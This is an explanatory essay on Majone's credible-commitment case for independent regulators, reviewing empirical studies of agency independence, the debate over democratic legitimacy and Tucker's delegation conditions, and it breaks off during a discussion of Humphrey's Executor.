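# Majone's case for independent regulators and its use in arguments for an independent AI regulator

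## Why did Majone want regulators that politicians cannot direct?

Giandomenico Majone, an Italian political scientist born in 1932, studied mathematics and earned a doctorate in statistics before turning to the study of government. From 1986 to 1995 he was professor of public policy at the European University Institute in Florence. Western European governments were then selling off telephone, gas, water and electricity companies, and the European Community, now the European Union, was issuing more and more rules. Majone argued that these developments were producing a new kind of state, which needed regulators whom elected politicians could not direct. *The rise of the regulatory state in Europe* (1994) is his best-known account of this new kind of state. He developed the work further in the book *Regulating Europe* (1996) and in a series of papers over the next five years.

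Majone calls a state "regulatory" when it governs mainly by making and enforcing rules, rather than by owning industries, taxing and spending. *From the positive to the regulatory state* (1997) contrasts it with the "positive" state of the post-war decades, in which politicians fought over the budget, and ministries and nationalised firms carried out policy. In the regulatory state, the fight is over who controls the rules, and agencies, experts and judges take over much of the work.

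Privatisation contributed to this change, because a private monopoly needs someone to control its prices. Britain opened an Office of Telecommunications in 1984 and had added offices for gas, water and electricity by 1990. In Brussels, the cause was the Community's small budget. Majone pointed out that it came to less than 1.3 per cent of the Community's gross domestic product, but that rules cost the Community little because firms and national governments paid to carry them out. Between 1967 and 1987 the Commission, the Community's executive, introduced almost 200 environmental measures, although the founding treaty did not mention the environment. A later survey, *The independence of regulatory authorities*, judged that the thesis had proved more accurate than many sceptics expected.

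The typical body of the regulatory state is what political scientists call a non-majoritarian institution. *Theory and Practice of Delegation to Non-Majoritarian Institutions* (Thatcher and Stone Sweet, 2002) defines this as a governmental body that has some public authority of its own but is neither elected by voters nor directly managed by elected officials. Central banks and competition authorities are examples. Majone argues that politicians give power to such bodies to make their own promises credible.

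### Promises that nobody believes

In 1994 Majone used the idea mainly to explain why governments give powers to the European Commission. If several countries agree to fine factories that pollute, each government is still tempted to go easy on its own firms. Outsiders can hardly tell whether a government is honestly trying to enforce the rules, because officials bargain with firms over what counts as compliance. The firms expect leniency and behave accordingly. The Commission deals with firms in every member state, so if it enforced the rules weakly in one case, it would lose the respect of many more firms than a national government would. Majone concluded that the Commission had more to gain from being tough.

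Two years later, Majone made the claim about democracies in general in a working paper, *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility: Why Democracies Need Non-Majoritarian Institutions* (1996). He set out the argument in *The regulatory state and its legitimacy problems* (1998). Democracy is government *pro tempore*, for a limited time, a phrase he took from the political scientist Juan Linz. Much of the value of regular elections is that they restrain the winners, but they also leave politicians with little reason to pursue policies that will succeed only after the next vote. And no legislature can bind the one that follows it, so a new majority may undo what the old one promised. Majone had added in 1997 that this can happen even between elections, since any assembly contains many possible majorities whose wishes may differ.

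People whose decisions depend on future policy can see all of this, so they act much as if nobody had made the promise. The government lacks a credible commitment, which is a promise that others believe because breaking it would be impossible or too damaging for whoever made it. Majone's remedy is to delegate the power to decide to an agency outside the ministerial chain of command. A politician who wants to break the promise must then get past the agency first, which gives the politician a reason not to try.

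Even a government that stayed in power forever and never changed its aims could find that nobody believed it. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed why in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Economists call the problem time inconsistency: a policy that is best to announce stops being the best one to carry out once others have acted on it. In one of the paper's examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. But once houses stand there, protecting them becomes the sensible course, and people who foresee this go ahead and build. The same problem arises with patents. The promise of a patent encourages invention, but once the invention exists, the public would gain from free copying.

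Majone's argument covers both turnover and time inconsistency. A government worried about its own future temptations may be glad to use an independent agency to limit its own later choices. But if it is worried about the next election, it uses the agency to limit opponents whom the voters may choose precisely because they want a different policy, which is much harder to defend. Majone's argument is therefore strongest where the same government, with the same aims, would later want to break its word, as with the privatised utilities.

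### The power station

A power station is of little use for anything except generating power, so a company that has built one cannot take its money elsewhere. According to Majone, politicians may then use regulation to push prices below long-run average cost, which amounts to expropriating the investment without seizing the plant. Politicians can win votes this way because a utility's customers often include the whole population.

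In an invented example, a power plant costs 100 to build and 20 to run over its life. The government promises to set prices so that the owner receives 130, a profit of 10. After the company builds the plant, the government cuts the revenue to 25. The owner keeps the plant running because 25 still covers the running cost of 20. This leaves the owner with a loss of 95, while closing the plant would lose the full 100. Consumers save 105, which is why the government is tempted to break its promise. A company that foresees this does not build the plant, and consumers who were willing to pay the promised price get no electricity.

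The promise is credible only if breaking it would do the government at least as much political damage as the government would gain. If the government values its consumers' savings at face value, it gains 105 by breaking the promise. Suppose that going back on a minister's word does damage equivalent to 40, through bad headlines and lost trust. The company then knows the promise isn't credible and doesn't build. If an agency sets the price, ministers would have to amend its statute or publicly force out its head to break the promise. That might raise the damage to 120, which is more than the government would gain, so the company builds.

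Concern for its reputation can sometimes make a government keep its promises without an independent agency. If companies would build one such plant in every term of office, each worth 30 to voters at the promised price, but would never build again after one betrayal, a government that gave future terms nearly full weight would keep its word. But a government might count each term at half the weight of the one before, because it may no longer be in office to enjoy the benefit. It would then value all the future plants together at 30 (15, then 7.5, then 3.75 and so on), far less than the 105 it can have now by breaking its word. So short terms of office do harm even where nobody's opinions change, because they give a government less reason to protect its reputation.

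The example also suggests why a politician focused on the next election would agree to give up the power. The company starts building as soon as it believes the promise, so a long-term commitment can bring benefits within the current term. This motive depends on somebody being ready to act now because of the promise. Majone lists both short-sightedness and poor credibility as weaknesses of democracy, but delegation benefits the politician quickly only when the problem is credibility. If a policy's benefits all come after the next election and no investor is waiting, a short-sighted government has little reason to set up the agency.

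### How to make interference expensive

In *The Credibility Crisis of Community Regulation*, Majone (2000) put the condition on political cost into institutional terms. He accepted that politicians must sometimes be able to overrule an agency when an issue has broad social implications, but argued that the procedure for doing so should carry high political costs and "make the interference plain for all to see". He offered German competition law as a useful, if imperfect, model. A case he had described two years earlier shows the model's limits. The economics minister overruled the Federal Cartel Office and let the industrial group Daimler-Benz merge with the aerospace firm MBB. Majone calls the case exceptional, but the inequality predicts such interference when a government wants something badly enough.

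The European Central Bank is at the other end of the range. Its status rests on a treaty and, Majone notes, can change only if every member state agrees, with minor exceptions. By contrast, an ordinary parliamentary majority could have changed the law that made Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, independent.

Majone borrowed a second device from the economics of central banking. In a 1985 model by the economist Kenneth Rogoff, the government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government or the median voter does. The banker then has less to gain from surprise inflation, so people can believe the promise of stable prices without a threat of penalties for breaking it. Majone extended this argument to regulators. He observed that agency heads often have a personal commitment to the environment, competition or consumers, and so care more about the agency's statutory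 goals than the government does.

Majone should have taken more care in extending Rogoff's device to regulators. A regulator with unusual zeal for consumers might cut the power station's price sooner than a minister would. The device works only when the delegate's zeal favours keeping the promise, and for a utility that means choosing somebody who cares about future supply at least as much as about this year's bills.

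Majone drew a historical example from the economic historian Werner Troesken. Cities regulated American utilities through the nineteenth century, but between 1907 and 1922 nearly thirty states created utility commissions to take over the task. On this account, the states stepped in because cities could not commit themselves to stable rules, and the commissions kept cities from imposing burdens that would have deterred future investment.

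The episode fits the theory, but it also fits the economist George Stigler's view, summarised in Majone's 1994 article, that an industry acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. Utilities had good reason to want a regulator beyond the reach of city politicians, and Majone himself says that they tried to fend such politicians off. Commissions could have appeared in the same states in the same years whether they protected investors only from expropriation or from any unwelcome price cut. To tell which they did, one would need to know what happened to prices and investment afterwards.

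### Other reasons to delegate

Older accounts held that politicians hire specialists because they lack the knowledge to write detailed policy themselves. Majone replied that politicians write very detailed tax law when they want to, and that ministries and parliamentary committees can employ their own experts. Since a legislature can get expertise without giving up control, the need for expertise does not by itself explain why regulators are independent.

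Another explanation is that legislators delegate to save time and effort in reaching decisions. The more exactly a bill spells out who gains and who loses, the harder it is to assemble a majority for it, and working out the details takes time away from other bills. Legislators can avoid this by passing a vague law and leaving the rest to an agency. Others have thought that legislators mainly want to escape blame, so they let an agency make the decisions that will anger people. Against this theory, Majone used a point made by one of its main proponents, the political scientist Morris Fiorina. A broad grant of power leaves legislators unsure what the agency will do with it, so cautious ones ought to prefer a narrow grant.

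Majone accepted that decision costs and blame partly explain delegation, but his main objection was that they do not explain its timing. Parliaments have always been short of time and politicians have always disliked blame, yet European governments seldom created independent agencies before the late twentieth century and then created a great many. Majone thought credibility had become more valuable by then. Economies had grown more dependent on one another, and although a government can force its own citizens, at some expense, to comply with a policy they do not believe in, it cannot force foreign investors or other governments. Newer kinds of regulation also work only if they change the expectations of millions of people, and ministry orders do that badly. And privatisation had replaced state ownership with private shareholders, who could refuse to invest if they feared expropriation.

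This last point is the most persuasive, because it ties a particular change in policy to a particular kind of agency. Growing complexity is weaker evidence for him, since it would also increase the demand for experts. In 1997 Majone still named expertise as one of two advantages of independent agencies, and he thought their real advantage was combining it with continuity. Thatcher and Stone Sweet list commitment, expertise, efficiency and blame avoidance as common reasons for delegating, and note that they may overlap in any one case. They also doubt that such reasons are enough, because the usefulness of delegation does not explain how politicians came to see it as the answer, and because forms of organisation also spread from one country to another. Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, examined empirically whether the credibility explanation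 fits the agencies that governments created.

### Agents and trustees

If the purpose of delegation is credibility, the usual way of thinking about it is misleading. Political scientists mostly use a model from economics in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. The agent knows more about the work and may have its own aims, so its decisions drift away from what the principal wanted, which Thatcher and Stone Sweet call "agency loss". The principal limits this drift beforehand by drawing the agent's powers narrowly, and afterwards by monitoring and correcting the agent. In this model, the ideal agent would want exactly what the principal wants.

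That ideal agent is useless to a government trying to make a promise believable, because a regulator who shared the minister's wishes would cut the power station's revenue to 25 as soon as the minister wanted it. Majone (2001), in *Two Logics of Delegation*, therefore separated delegation for efficiency, which calls for an agent who shares the principal's aims, from delegation for credibility. The latter calls for a trustee, who is valuable because they serve a fixed purpose even when those who appointed them currently want something else. Majone called this relationship fiduciary, the legal term for a trustee's duty, and in *Nonmajoritarian Institutions and the Limits of Democratic Governance* he made the fiduciary principle central to how such institutions should work.

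The distinction between an agent and a trustee clears up a tension in Majone's earlier papers. In 1997, as part of his answer on accountability, he cited American studies as evidence that legislators can keep agencies in check. The studies found that the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer regulator, changed its policies when the preferences of the congressional committees overseeing it changed. That responsiveness is desirable in an agent but a flaw in a trustee, because an agency that follows its committee cannot reassure anyone who fears what the next committee will want.

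One institution can be both a trustee and an agent. Thatcher and Stone Sweet relay Majone's example of the European Commission, which acts as a trustee when it enforces the competition rules, because the treaty itself gives it that power. It is closer to an agent when it applies ordinary European legislation. They infer that a change in what the principals want should affect a trustee's decisions less than an agent's.

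A trustee can also lose its distance from politics. In January 1994 the full Commission approved a merger of three European tube manufacturers against the advice of its own competition commissioner, Karel Van Miert. Later treaty changes gave the European Parliament a vote on the Commission's president and members. Majone warned in 2000 that a more political Commission would face the same commitment problem as every elected government, and he proposed moving regulatory powers to agencies at some distance from it. He could not say in general how much distance is enough. Discretion comes in degrees, and Thatcher and Stone Sweet concede that nobody has worked out how much of it makes an agent a trustee.

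## Do independent regulators make policy more credible?

A government may create an independent agency to make investors believe its promises, but investors may still doubt them. Evidence about why governments create agencies therefore does not prove that the agencies work. Researchers know more about the motives than about the results, because they can assess an agency's legal independence by reading its statute but have trouble agreeing on what good regulation is.

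### Why governments create independent agencies

Gilardi began by measuring formal independence, which is the independence the law gives an agency. His index has 21 indicators, each scored from 0 to 1, such as the length of the head's term, who can overturn the agency's decisions and where its money comes from. On dismissal, for example, an agency gets 1 if nobody can dismiss its head, 0.67 if dismissal is possible only for reasons unrelated to policy, and 0 if whoever appointed the head can dismiss them at will. Gilardi grouped the indicators under five headings: the head, the board, relations with government and parliament, finances and organisation, and regulatory powers. He averaged the indicators under each heading, then averaged the five results.

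This way of averaging weights the indicators oddly. The heading for the agency's head contains six indicators, so the rule on dismissing the head makes up only a thirtieth of the total score, while the single indicator under regulatory powers makes up a fifth. If a government gave itself the right to sack the head at will, the score would fall by only about 0.03, although on Majone's theory this would greatly damage the agency's credibility. Hanretty and Koop (2012), in *Shall the law set them free?*, used an index that estimates the weights from data and leaves out the agency's powers, which they treat as separate from its independence. The two indices still rank agencies similarly. Ennser-Jedenastik (2016), in *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, puts the correlation between them at 0.83.

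Gilardi scored 33 regulators of electricity, telecommunications, financial markets, food safety and medicines in seven countries for independence. He gave a zero where a ministry did the regulating. The Belgian and Italian energy regulators scored highest, at 0.75. Economic regulators scored higher than those for food and medicines. Scores were also higher in countries with few veto players, the political actors who must agree before a policy can change. The type of regulation, the number of veto players and the interaction between them accounted for just under half of the variation in scores.

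The gap between economic and social regulation supports the credibility explanation, since investors most need reassurance. Gilardi later extended the comparison to 17 countries and seven sectors, and *The independence of regulatory authorities* names the high scores of utility regulators as the strongest finding of that work. But Majone had expected social regulation to need credibility just as much. He had also tied the rise of agencies to dependence on foreign investors, but Gilardi found no sign that countries more open to trade and foreign investment had more independent regulators.

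The finding on veto players is weaker support for the credibility theory than it looks. A country where many parties must agree to any change already has fairly stable policy, so it may have less need for an independent agency. But an agency is also worth more in such a country, because a later government will find it hard to abolish. Gilardi knew of both arguments and used the data to choose between them, so either result would have been compatible with the theory. *The Same, But Different* (Gilardi 2007) then found the opposite relationship for central banks. Before the Maastricht Treaty, which made independence a condition of joining the euro, central banks were more independent in countries with many veto players. Gilardi called this a major puzzle, because the credibility theory explains the independence of regulators and central banks in much the same way.

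Because the zeros stand for ministries, Gilardi's results also mix whether a government created an agency with how much independence it granted. Elgie and McMenamin (2004), in *Credible commitment, political uncertainty, or policy complexity?*, looked only at bodies that already existed. They scored 33 French authorities, basing half of each score on how members get and keep their posts and half on the body's powers. The Cinema Ombudsman scored lowest at 0.17, and the broadcasting and telecommunications regulators scored highest at 0.87. In their data, the ten authorities coded as regulating newly opened markets average 0.66, compared with 0.42 for the other 23.

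Independence in France also rose with the complexity of the policy, measured by the share of board seats legally reserved for people with relevant expertise. The anti-doping council and the airport noise authority have many such seats and score above 0.7 for independence, although neither had to reassure investors in a new market. The number of veto players and the risk of losing the next election made no difference. The published version, Elgie and McMenamin (2005), also explains independence by market opening and complexity. The complexity finding fits poorly with Majone's argument that a need for experts does not explain independence.

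Majone's distinction between agents and trustees can also be tested against the text of laws. If a trustee needs more freedom than an agent, laws that delegate for credibility should contain fewer restrictions than laws that delegate for efficiency. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of European legislation to see whether this holds for powers given to the Commission. To his surprise, restrictions in general were more likely to accompany delegation for credibility, but those that help national governments control the Commission were more likely to accompany delegation for efficiency. This pattern is compatible with the theory, because a trustee needs protection from the governments that appointed it, but strict rules about how it must act can help keep it to its purpose.

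### Copying and binding opponents

Governments may also create agencies because other governments have them. Gilardi (2005), in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Capitalism*, followed seven areas of regulation in 17 European countries from about 1950 to 2002 and estimated the chance that a government without an independent agency would create one in a given year. Privatising a utility raised the predicted chance from 4 to 14 per cent, as the credibility theory implies. But the chance also rose from 3 per cent when a tenth of the possible agencies in similar fields already existed to 33 per cent when nine-tenths did. A 1997 European directive on telecommunications had the largest effect, raising it from 3 to 42 per cent. The directive did not order governments to create agencies, but it made those that still owned much of a telephone company separate ownership from regulation. (Each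 pair of figures assumes different values for everything else, so only the change within a pair means much.)

Gilardi concluded that independent agencies had become the normal way to organise regulation, and that governments valued them partly as a symbol, whatever they achieved. His evidence that they were valued as a symbol is weak. He counted existing agencies, but a government might follow the majority because it admires the model, because it has learned that the model works, or because consultants recommend it everywhere. He argued that a government that was learning would give more weight to some agencies' experience than to others', which a simple count ignores, but this shows only that he did not measure learning. Still, the number of existing agencies had an effect even after he controlled for privatisation and the directive, so credibility cannot be the whole explanation. *The independence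 of regulatory authorities* suggests that diffusion between countries explains why agencies exist, and credibility explains how much independence they get.

The same 2005 study found that governments were more likely to create an agency when they risked losing office to parties with different aims, especially if they did not expect to return soon. This fits a desire to bind opponents, which Majone's argument also covers. Gilardi cites the claim that Margaret Thatcher's government wanted an independent telecommunications regulator partly to keep future Labour governments from controlling it. Christensen, Sitter and Sørensen (2005), in *Market Reform and Controversial Regulatory Administration*, add that politicians may want to blur who is responsible for risky decisions. An investor might be equally reassured in all these cases, so it is rarely possible to tell from a statute alone which motive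 produced it.

### Independence on paper and in practice

A statute can also be a poor guide to how an agency behaves. De facto independence is the freedom an agency has in practice, both from politicians and from the firms it regulates. In 2007 Portugal's government declined to reappoint the head of its competition authority, Abel Mateus, who had quarrelled with ministers over tough measures against former state-owned utilities. His term was ending, so ministers didn't need to dismiss him or change the law. His successor could infer that quarrelling with ministers risked the same outcome.

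Hanretty and Koop studied the careers of 321 chief executives at 87 agencies in Western Europe. They treated an agency as less independent in practice if its chiefs changed often or tended to leave within six months of a change of government. Agencies with more formal independence, meaning stronger protections in their statutes, were also more independent in practice, but the effect was modest. A typical difference in formal independence (one standard deviation) was associated with a gain of about 0.2 on a scale where agencies typically differ by 0.8. A typical difference in the rule of law, roughly that between Spain and the United Kingdom, was associated with a gain of about 0.5.

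The raw correlation between formal and actual independence in their data was only 0.03. The link appears once they control for the rule of law and the number of veto players, which suggests that strong statutes are somewhat more common where other conditions are poor. They calculate that for the Greek financial regulator to become as independent as its German counterpart, Greece would need Norway's rule of law and one of the strongest statutes in the sample.

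Long tenure is an imperfect measure because a chief executive may have kept the job by pleasing ministers. Hanretty and Koop checked the longest-serving chiefs and found little sign of this. But Ennser-Jedenastik found that politicians exert influence earlier, when they choose whom to appoint. He traced the party ties of about 700 senior appointees at more than 100 agencies in 16 countries between 1996 and 2013. The predicted chance that an appointee had ties to a governing party rose from 3 per cent at the least independent agencies to between 26 and 28 per cent at the most independent. He argues that this is because politicians who cannot give an agency orders have more reason to appoint people who already agree with them.

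The same pattern could arise if countries where parties hand out many public posts also write strong statutes because nobody trusts the parties. But the relationship remained after Ennser-Jedenastik allowed for lasting differences between countries. Party ties do not prove obedience, and an appointee with a secure term can act against the wishes of the minister who chose them. The two studies are compatible because a strong statute may protect regulators once they are in office and therefore make governments choose them more carefully.

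Thatcher (2005), in *The third force?*, found a more favourable result in four European countries between 1990 and 2001. Elected politicians there did not use their powers to appoint party politicians, force regulators out early, reverse their decisions or cut their budgets. The findings may differ partly because Ennser-Jedenastik used a broader definition that included ordinary party members and former political aides. Thatcher offered two readings of his result. Politicians may have accepted the agencies' autonomy because they benefited from it, or they may have had other means of control and not needed their formal powers. They would also have had no reason to overrule regulators who always did what they wanted.

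Openness can give an agency some independence that its statute does not. Christensen and colleagues report that Kenneth Clarke, Britain's finance minister in the mid-1990s, saw publishing the minutes of his meetings with the Bank of England as the decisive step towards its independence. Anyone could then see when he had rejected the Bank's advice. The Bank became formally independent only after Labour won the 1997 election. This is close to Majone's recommendation that interference should be possible but visible.

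### Capture by the regulated industry

An agency independent of ministers may still serve the firms it regulates, which economists call capture. This can happen without bribery, because staff may hope for jobs in the industry, depend on firms for information, or hear from firms more often than from anyone else. Christensen and colleagues give the example of British farming, whose close relationship with its regulators contributed to the crisis over BSE ("mad cow disease").

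Capture is a problem for Majone's theory because a captured regulator can be credible to investors. In the power station example, the government promised the owner revenue of 130. A captured regulator might allow 160. The company would build the plant, so the agency would be a success if judged by investment, but consumers would pay 30 more than the promise required. New competitors would also have reason to stay away if they expected the regulator to favour the former monopoly. Credibility therefore has to include promises made to consumers and entrants, and protecting the regulator from politicians does nothing to secure those promises.

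The political scientist Martino Maggetti studied how independent 16 regulators were from politicians and from firms. *The independence of regulatory authorities* reports that he found formal independence neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Germany's financial regulator had more freedom from politicians than its statute suggested, and Sweden's had less. Older agencies tended to be freer of politicians, while those most active in European networks of regulators tended to be freer of industry, perhaps because colleagues abroad gave them information and support. Sixteen cases are too few to establish how common capture is, but they are evidence against the view that industry always captures its regulators.

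### Do the agencies regulate better?

Central banks provide the best evidence that delegation can help a government keep a promise, because inflation is a single number that everybody can check. Most studies find lower inflation where the central bank is more independent, although Ennser-Jedenastik notes that the result depends on the countries and years chosen. Gilardi cites work by Philip Keefer and David Stasavage in which independence lowered inflation only in countries with relatively strong checks and balances, which suggests that independence has little effect where one party can easily revoke it.

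Regulators' performance has no single measure comparable to the inflation rate for central banks. Their statutes give them several vague goals, and a consumer, a producer and a minister may each judge the same decision differently. For these reasons, *The independence of regulatory authorities* (2010) called the effect of independence on performance a largely unanswered question. There is good evidence that investors prefer countries where policy is hard to change. This supports Majone's view that policy is less credible when politicians can easily change it, but the evidence mostly concerns constitutions and veto players, so it does not show that independent regulators solve the problem.

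Maggetti tried to measure credibility indirectly by analysing how newspapers judged the British and Swiss competition commissions in 2006 and 2007. Coverage of the British commission was favourable about its credibility but unfavourable about its efficiency. The Swiss commission had considerable freedom from politicians but lacked credibility in the press, apparently because it seemed too close to business. Newspapers' judgement has some bearing on whether people believe a regulator, though it is a poor guide to the quality of regulation.

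Britain's Financial Services Authority is a harder case for supporters of independence. It had more than 2,500 staff, wide powers and independence on paper and in practice, yet it did not prevent the financial crisis that began in 2008. Critics blamed its "light-touch" approach. Its failure does not refute Majone, who claimed that independence makes commitments believable, not that it makes them wise. A government that commits to a bad policy through an independent agency will find the mistake harder to correct.

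Even a clear statistical link between independent regulators and good results would leave the cause uncertain. Suppose ten countries have reliable courts and attract investment of 100 each, while ten others have unreliable courts and attract 50 each. Eight of the reliable countries have an independent regulator, but only two of the unreliable ones do, and the regulators have no effect at all. Countries with a regulator would average 90, and those without would average 60. A researcher who ignored the courts would credit the regulators with a gain of 30 that came entirely from reliable courts, which already held governments to their word.

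The error can also run in the opposite direction. If less trusted governments are the most eager to create agencies, as Gilardi's results on veto players suggest, a simple comparison would make agencies look ineffective even if they helped. Researchers can adjust for the rule of law, but they cannot measure everything that makes a government trustworthy. Studying agencies that governments created under outside pressure would help, because the decision to create them would depend less on how trustworthy the government was. The 1997 telecommunications directive comes close to such a case, but Europe was opening its telephone markets to competition at the same time, which could have raised investment by itself.

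## Can regulators nobody elected be democratically legitimate?

An agency that makes policy more credible does so by taking decisions away from people voters can remove. The objection that this is undemocratic is old. Majone quotes the philosopher John Locke, who held that a legislature cannot pass on its power because it has only borrowed it from the people. In 1955 the political scientist Marver Bernstein called the independence of American regulatory commissions a serious danger to political democracy.

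Majone accepted part of Locke's point. He wrote in 1998 that elected politicians can transfer their powers to an agency but not their legitimacy. He counted this loss of legitimacy among the drawbacks of delegation and thought it might sometimes be the largest. An agency therefore cannot answer its critics just by pointing out that an elected parliament created it.

Germany's constitutional court had relied on a similar argument in 1993, when it reasoned that the treaty creating the European Union was legitimate because democratic states had signed it. Majone thought this might be enough for the parts of the Union where governments bargain with one another. But he thought the Commission and the European courts needed another source of authority, because they must sometimes protect citizens' treaty rights against the wishes of most governments.

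### How an agency earns legitimacy

Majone argued that an agency has to earn its legitimacy through how it works and what it achieves. It needs a narrow mandate so that outsiders can compare its results with its objectives, a check he called accountability by results. An agency with many objectives can excuse failure at one by pointing to success at another.

The agency should also have to publish reasons for its decisions, which Majone considered the simplest and most effective way to make it accountable. Published reasons give critics and other experts something to dispute, and they help judges decide whether the agency has stayed within the law. His model was the US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. From the 1960s, American judges read stricter requirements into the act's general terms. Eventually an agency writing a rule had to produce a fuller record than Congress had originally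 expected even for court-like hearings.

Majone used Britain as a contrast. He cited Cento Veljanovski, a writer on regulation, who complained that English law encouraged regulators not to explain their decisions, because unexplained decisions were harder for courts to review. Utility regulators had even withheld facts about whether prices were reasonably related to costs.

Majone concluded that independence and accountability can support each other. European agencies were generally less independent and less accountable than American ones. The first head of Britain's National Rivers Authority resigned, allegedly because a minister wanted lenient pollution limits for a textile firm near the minister's constituency. If the authority had been required to justify each limit in public, that favour would have been harder to get.

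Accountability by results works well for central banks, but most regulators' success is much harder to measure. Judicial review and the duty to give reasons test only whether a decision is lawful and well argued, so a regulator could meet both standards with a policy that most voters reject. Majone therefore also had to explain why voters' wishes should not decide the policy.

### Efficiency and redistribution

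Majone thought politicians could delegate policies that can leave everyone, or nearly everyone, better off, because the task is mainly to find a good solution. Redistribution takes from some people to give to others, and no expert can say how much the rich owe the poor, so he left that choice to elected politicians.

Majone used this distinction to defend the European Union against the charge that it had a "democratic deficit". He disagreed with some critics who said that the Union would gain legitimacy from a social policy like those of its member states. Social policy, he argued, involves delicate judgements about efficiency and fairness, which only a fairly homogeneous political community can make legitimately. Surveys showed that most citizens opposed merging their health and social security systems. He also argued that the usual standards of democratic control were developed for states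 with almost unlimited powers to tax and spend, and did not fit a body with few such powers.

Majone also denied that democracy simply means majority rule. In a society divided by language, religion or ethnicity, one group could permanently outvote the others, and he cited research showing that such societies rely more on institutions that restrain majorities. This is a good argument for courts and federal arrangements, but a weaker one for an energy regulator, because the people who lose from its decisions are not usually a permanent minority.

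### How hard should it be to overrule an agency?

An agency with a narrow mandate still makes decisions that affect matters outside it. An environmental rule may lead to job losses, and a decision to block a merger may affect a government's industrial policy. Majone thought that only elected politicians should resolve such conflicts between values, so they must be able to overrule the agency. If they can do so very easily, the agency is not independent and adds nothing to credibility. But if overruling it is too difficult, the agency may lose legitimacy.

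The German Cartel Office lies between these extremes. When it blocks a merger because the merged firm would dominate a market, the firms can apply to the economics minister for permission. The minister must weigh the Office's findings against the benefits for the whole economy, and must also get an opinion from the Monopoly Commission, another independent body. The minister can still allow the merger, as in the Daimler-Benz case, but must do so openly and against published advice. Majone reported that ministers rarely gave this permission.

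By Majone's own rule, the European Central Bank is among the hardest institutions to justify, because its treaty status gives it the strongest protection. It also controls its own budget, and in 1998 its only formal duty of accountability was to present an annual report to the other European institutions. Majone saw some justification for this arrangement, because the new bank had to establish a reputation quickly and there was no European government that could set it a target. Yet he also wrote that a more satisfactory accountability structure would have been possible, and that the Bank's democratic deficit was already becoming a serious issue.

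The rule does not specify how much difficulty is right, and the same agency can be easy to overrule on one matter and hard to restrain on another. In 1990 the German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, imposed immediate monetary union with East Germany despite vocal opposition from the Bundesbank's president. But the bank still controlled interest rates, and it responded with high ones, which caused serious problems for governments across Europe. They affected borrowing costs even in countries that had no say over the bank.

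### Winners and losers

The philosopher Andreas Follesdal and the political scientist Simon Hix published the best-known reply to Majone in 2006, in *Why There Is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*. They accepted insulating a policy from politics if it benefits everyone, but argued that much European regulation creates losers as well as winners. The single market, for example, helps exporters but hurts firms that had a protected market at home. Limits on factory emissions impose costs on the factories. Follesdal and Hix placed many regulatory policies on a continuum between efficiency and redistribution.

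An invented example shows why efficiency is hard to separate from redistribution. An emissions rule gives people living near factories health benefits worth 100 and costs the factory owners 60. Many economists would call the rule efficient, because the residents could pay the owners 60 and still be 40 better off. But if nobody makes the residents pay, the owners lose 60. The regulator usually can't tax one group to compensate the other, so whether the rule leaves everyone better off depends on a decision that only elected politicians can make.

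Distribution matters even when nobody loses. One technical standard might be worth 8 to exporters and 2 to consumers, while another is worth 3 to exporters and 7 to consumers. Both groups gain under either standard and the total is always 10, so efficiency gives the regulator no reason to choose one over the other.

Follesdal and Hix also argued that a democracy needs an open contest over who leads and what direction policy should take, even though a benevolent ruler might happen to give people the policies they want. People often work out what they want by hearing rival politicians argue, so an agency cannot simply look up the public's preferences and carry them out. An opposition also has a reason to expose the government's failures and offer an alternative. In their view, the European Union lacked such a contest because parties fought elections to the European Parliament mainly over national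 issues. They wanted open competition for the leadership of the Commission, which would create the more political Commission that Majone had warned against.

In the power station example, any revenue above 120 would have covered the company's costs. Promising 130 instead of 125 moved 5 from consumers to the owner, so even this model case of credible commitment involved redistribution. Majone's distinction therefore does not separate policies into two kinds.

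A weaker version of Majone's argument is easier to defend. Once elected politicians have decided who should gain and by how much, an agency that follows their decision is not making that choice again. Delegation is then acceptable if the statute settles the main questions of distribution and a later majority can revisit them through an open procedure. Parties can contest the agency's mandate at elections, and the agency applies it between them. This works better for a national regulator, whose statute parliament can amend, than for the European Central Bank, whose mandate no single election can change. However, letting voters reopen the settlement gives investors less certainty that it will last.

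### Tucker's conditions

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, tried to say more exactly when delegation is justified in his book *Unelected Power* (2018). In his view, a legislature should give a policy to an agency insulated from day-to-day politics only under these conditions:

- The legislature can specify the goal, and society's preferences about it are reasonably stable.
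- Elected politicians would have trouble committing themselves to the policy.
- There is good reason to expect the agency's tools to work, and there are experts outside the agency who can judge its performance.
- The agency will not have to make big choices about distribution or society's values, or shift political power significantly.
- The legislature is able to oversee the agency, and the public can give its leaders the kind of esteem that makes them want to keep to the mandate.

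Tucker also set requirements for the agency's design. The law should set out the agency's purposes, powers and limits, who makes its decisions, and by what procedure. The agency should publish the principles that guide its discretion and enough information for others to monitor it. Politicians should decide in advance what happens in an emergency in which the agency reaches the limits of its powers.

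Majone's argument would also justify a government using an agency to bind its opponents. Tucker's condition about stable preferences addresses this weakness by ruling out such delegation when the country is divided over the goal, however credible the agency would make the policy. His test also means, as Majone had argued, that a need for expertise cannot by itself justify this degree of independence.

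The word "big" leaves a lot to judgement. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks bought government bonds on a huge scale, which tended to raise the value of assets that richer households mostly own. People can dispute whether that was a big distributional choice or a side effect of controlling inflation, and the banks made it under mandates that legislatures had written for calmer times. Tucker's conditions are more useful than Majone's line because they identify what people should argue about, but somebody still has to decide whether they are met.

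### The constitutional objection

In the United States, the dispute is also about who may dismiss a regulator. Congress created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 1914 with five commissioners, who serve seven-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same party. The law allowed the president to dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, a restriction known as for-cause protection.

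President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed a conservative commissioner, William Humphrey, without giving any such reason. Humphrey died soon afterwards, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt, holding that the FTC did not exercise executive power because its work was mainly "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Majone cited this decision in 1998 when he explained what independence meant for American regulators. He thought independence had a clearer meaning in the United States than in Europe.

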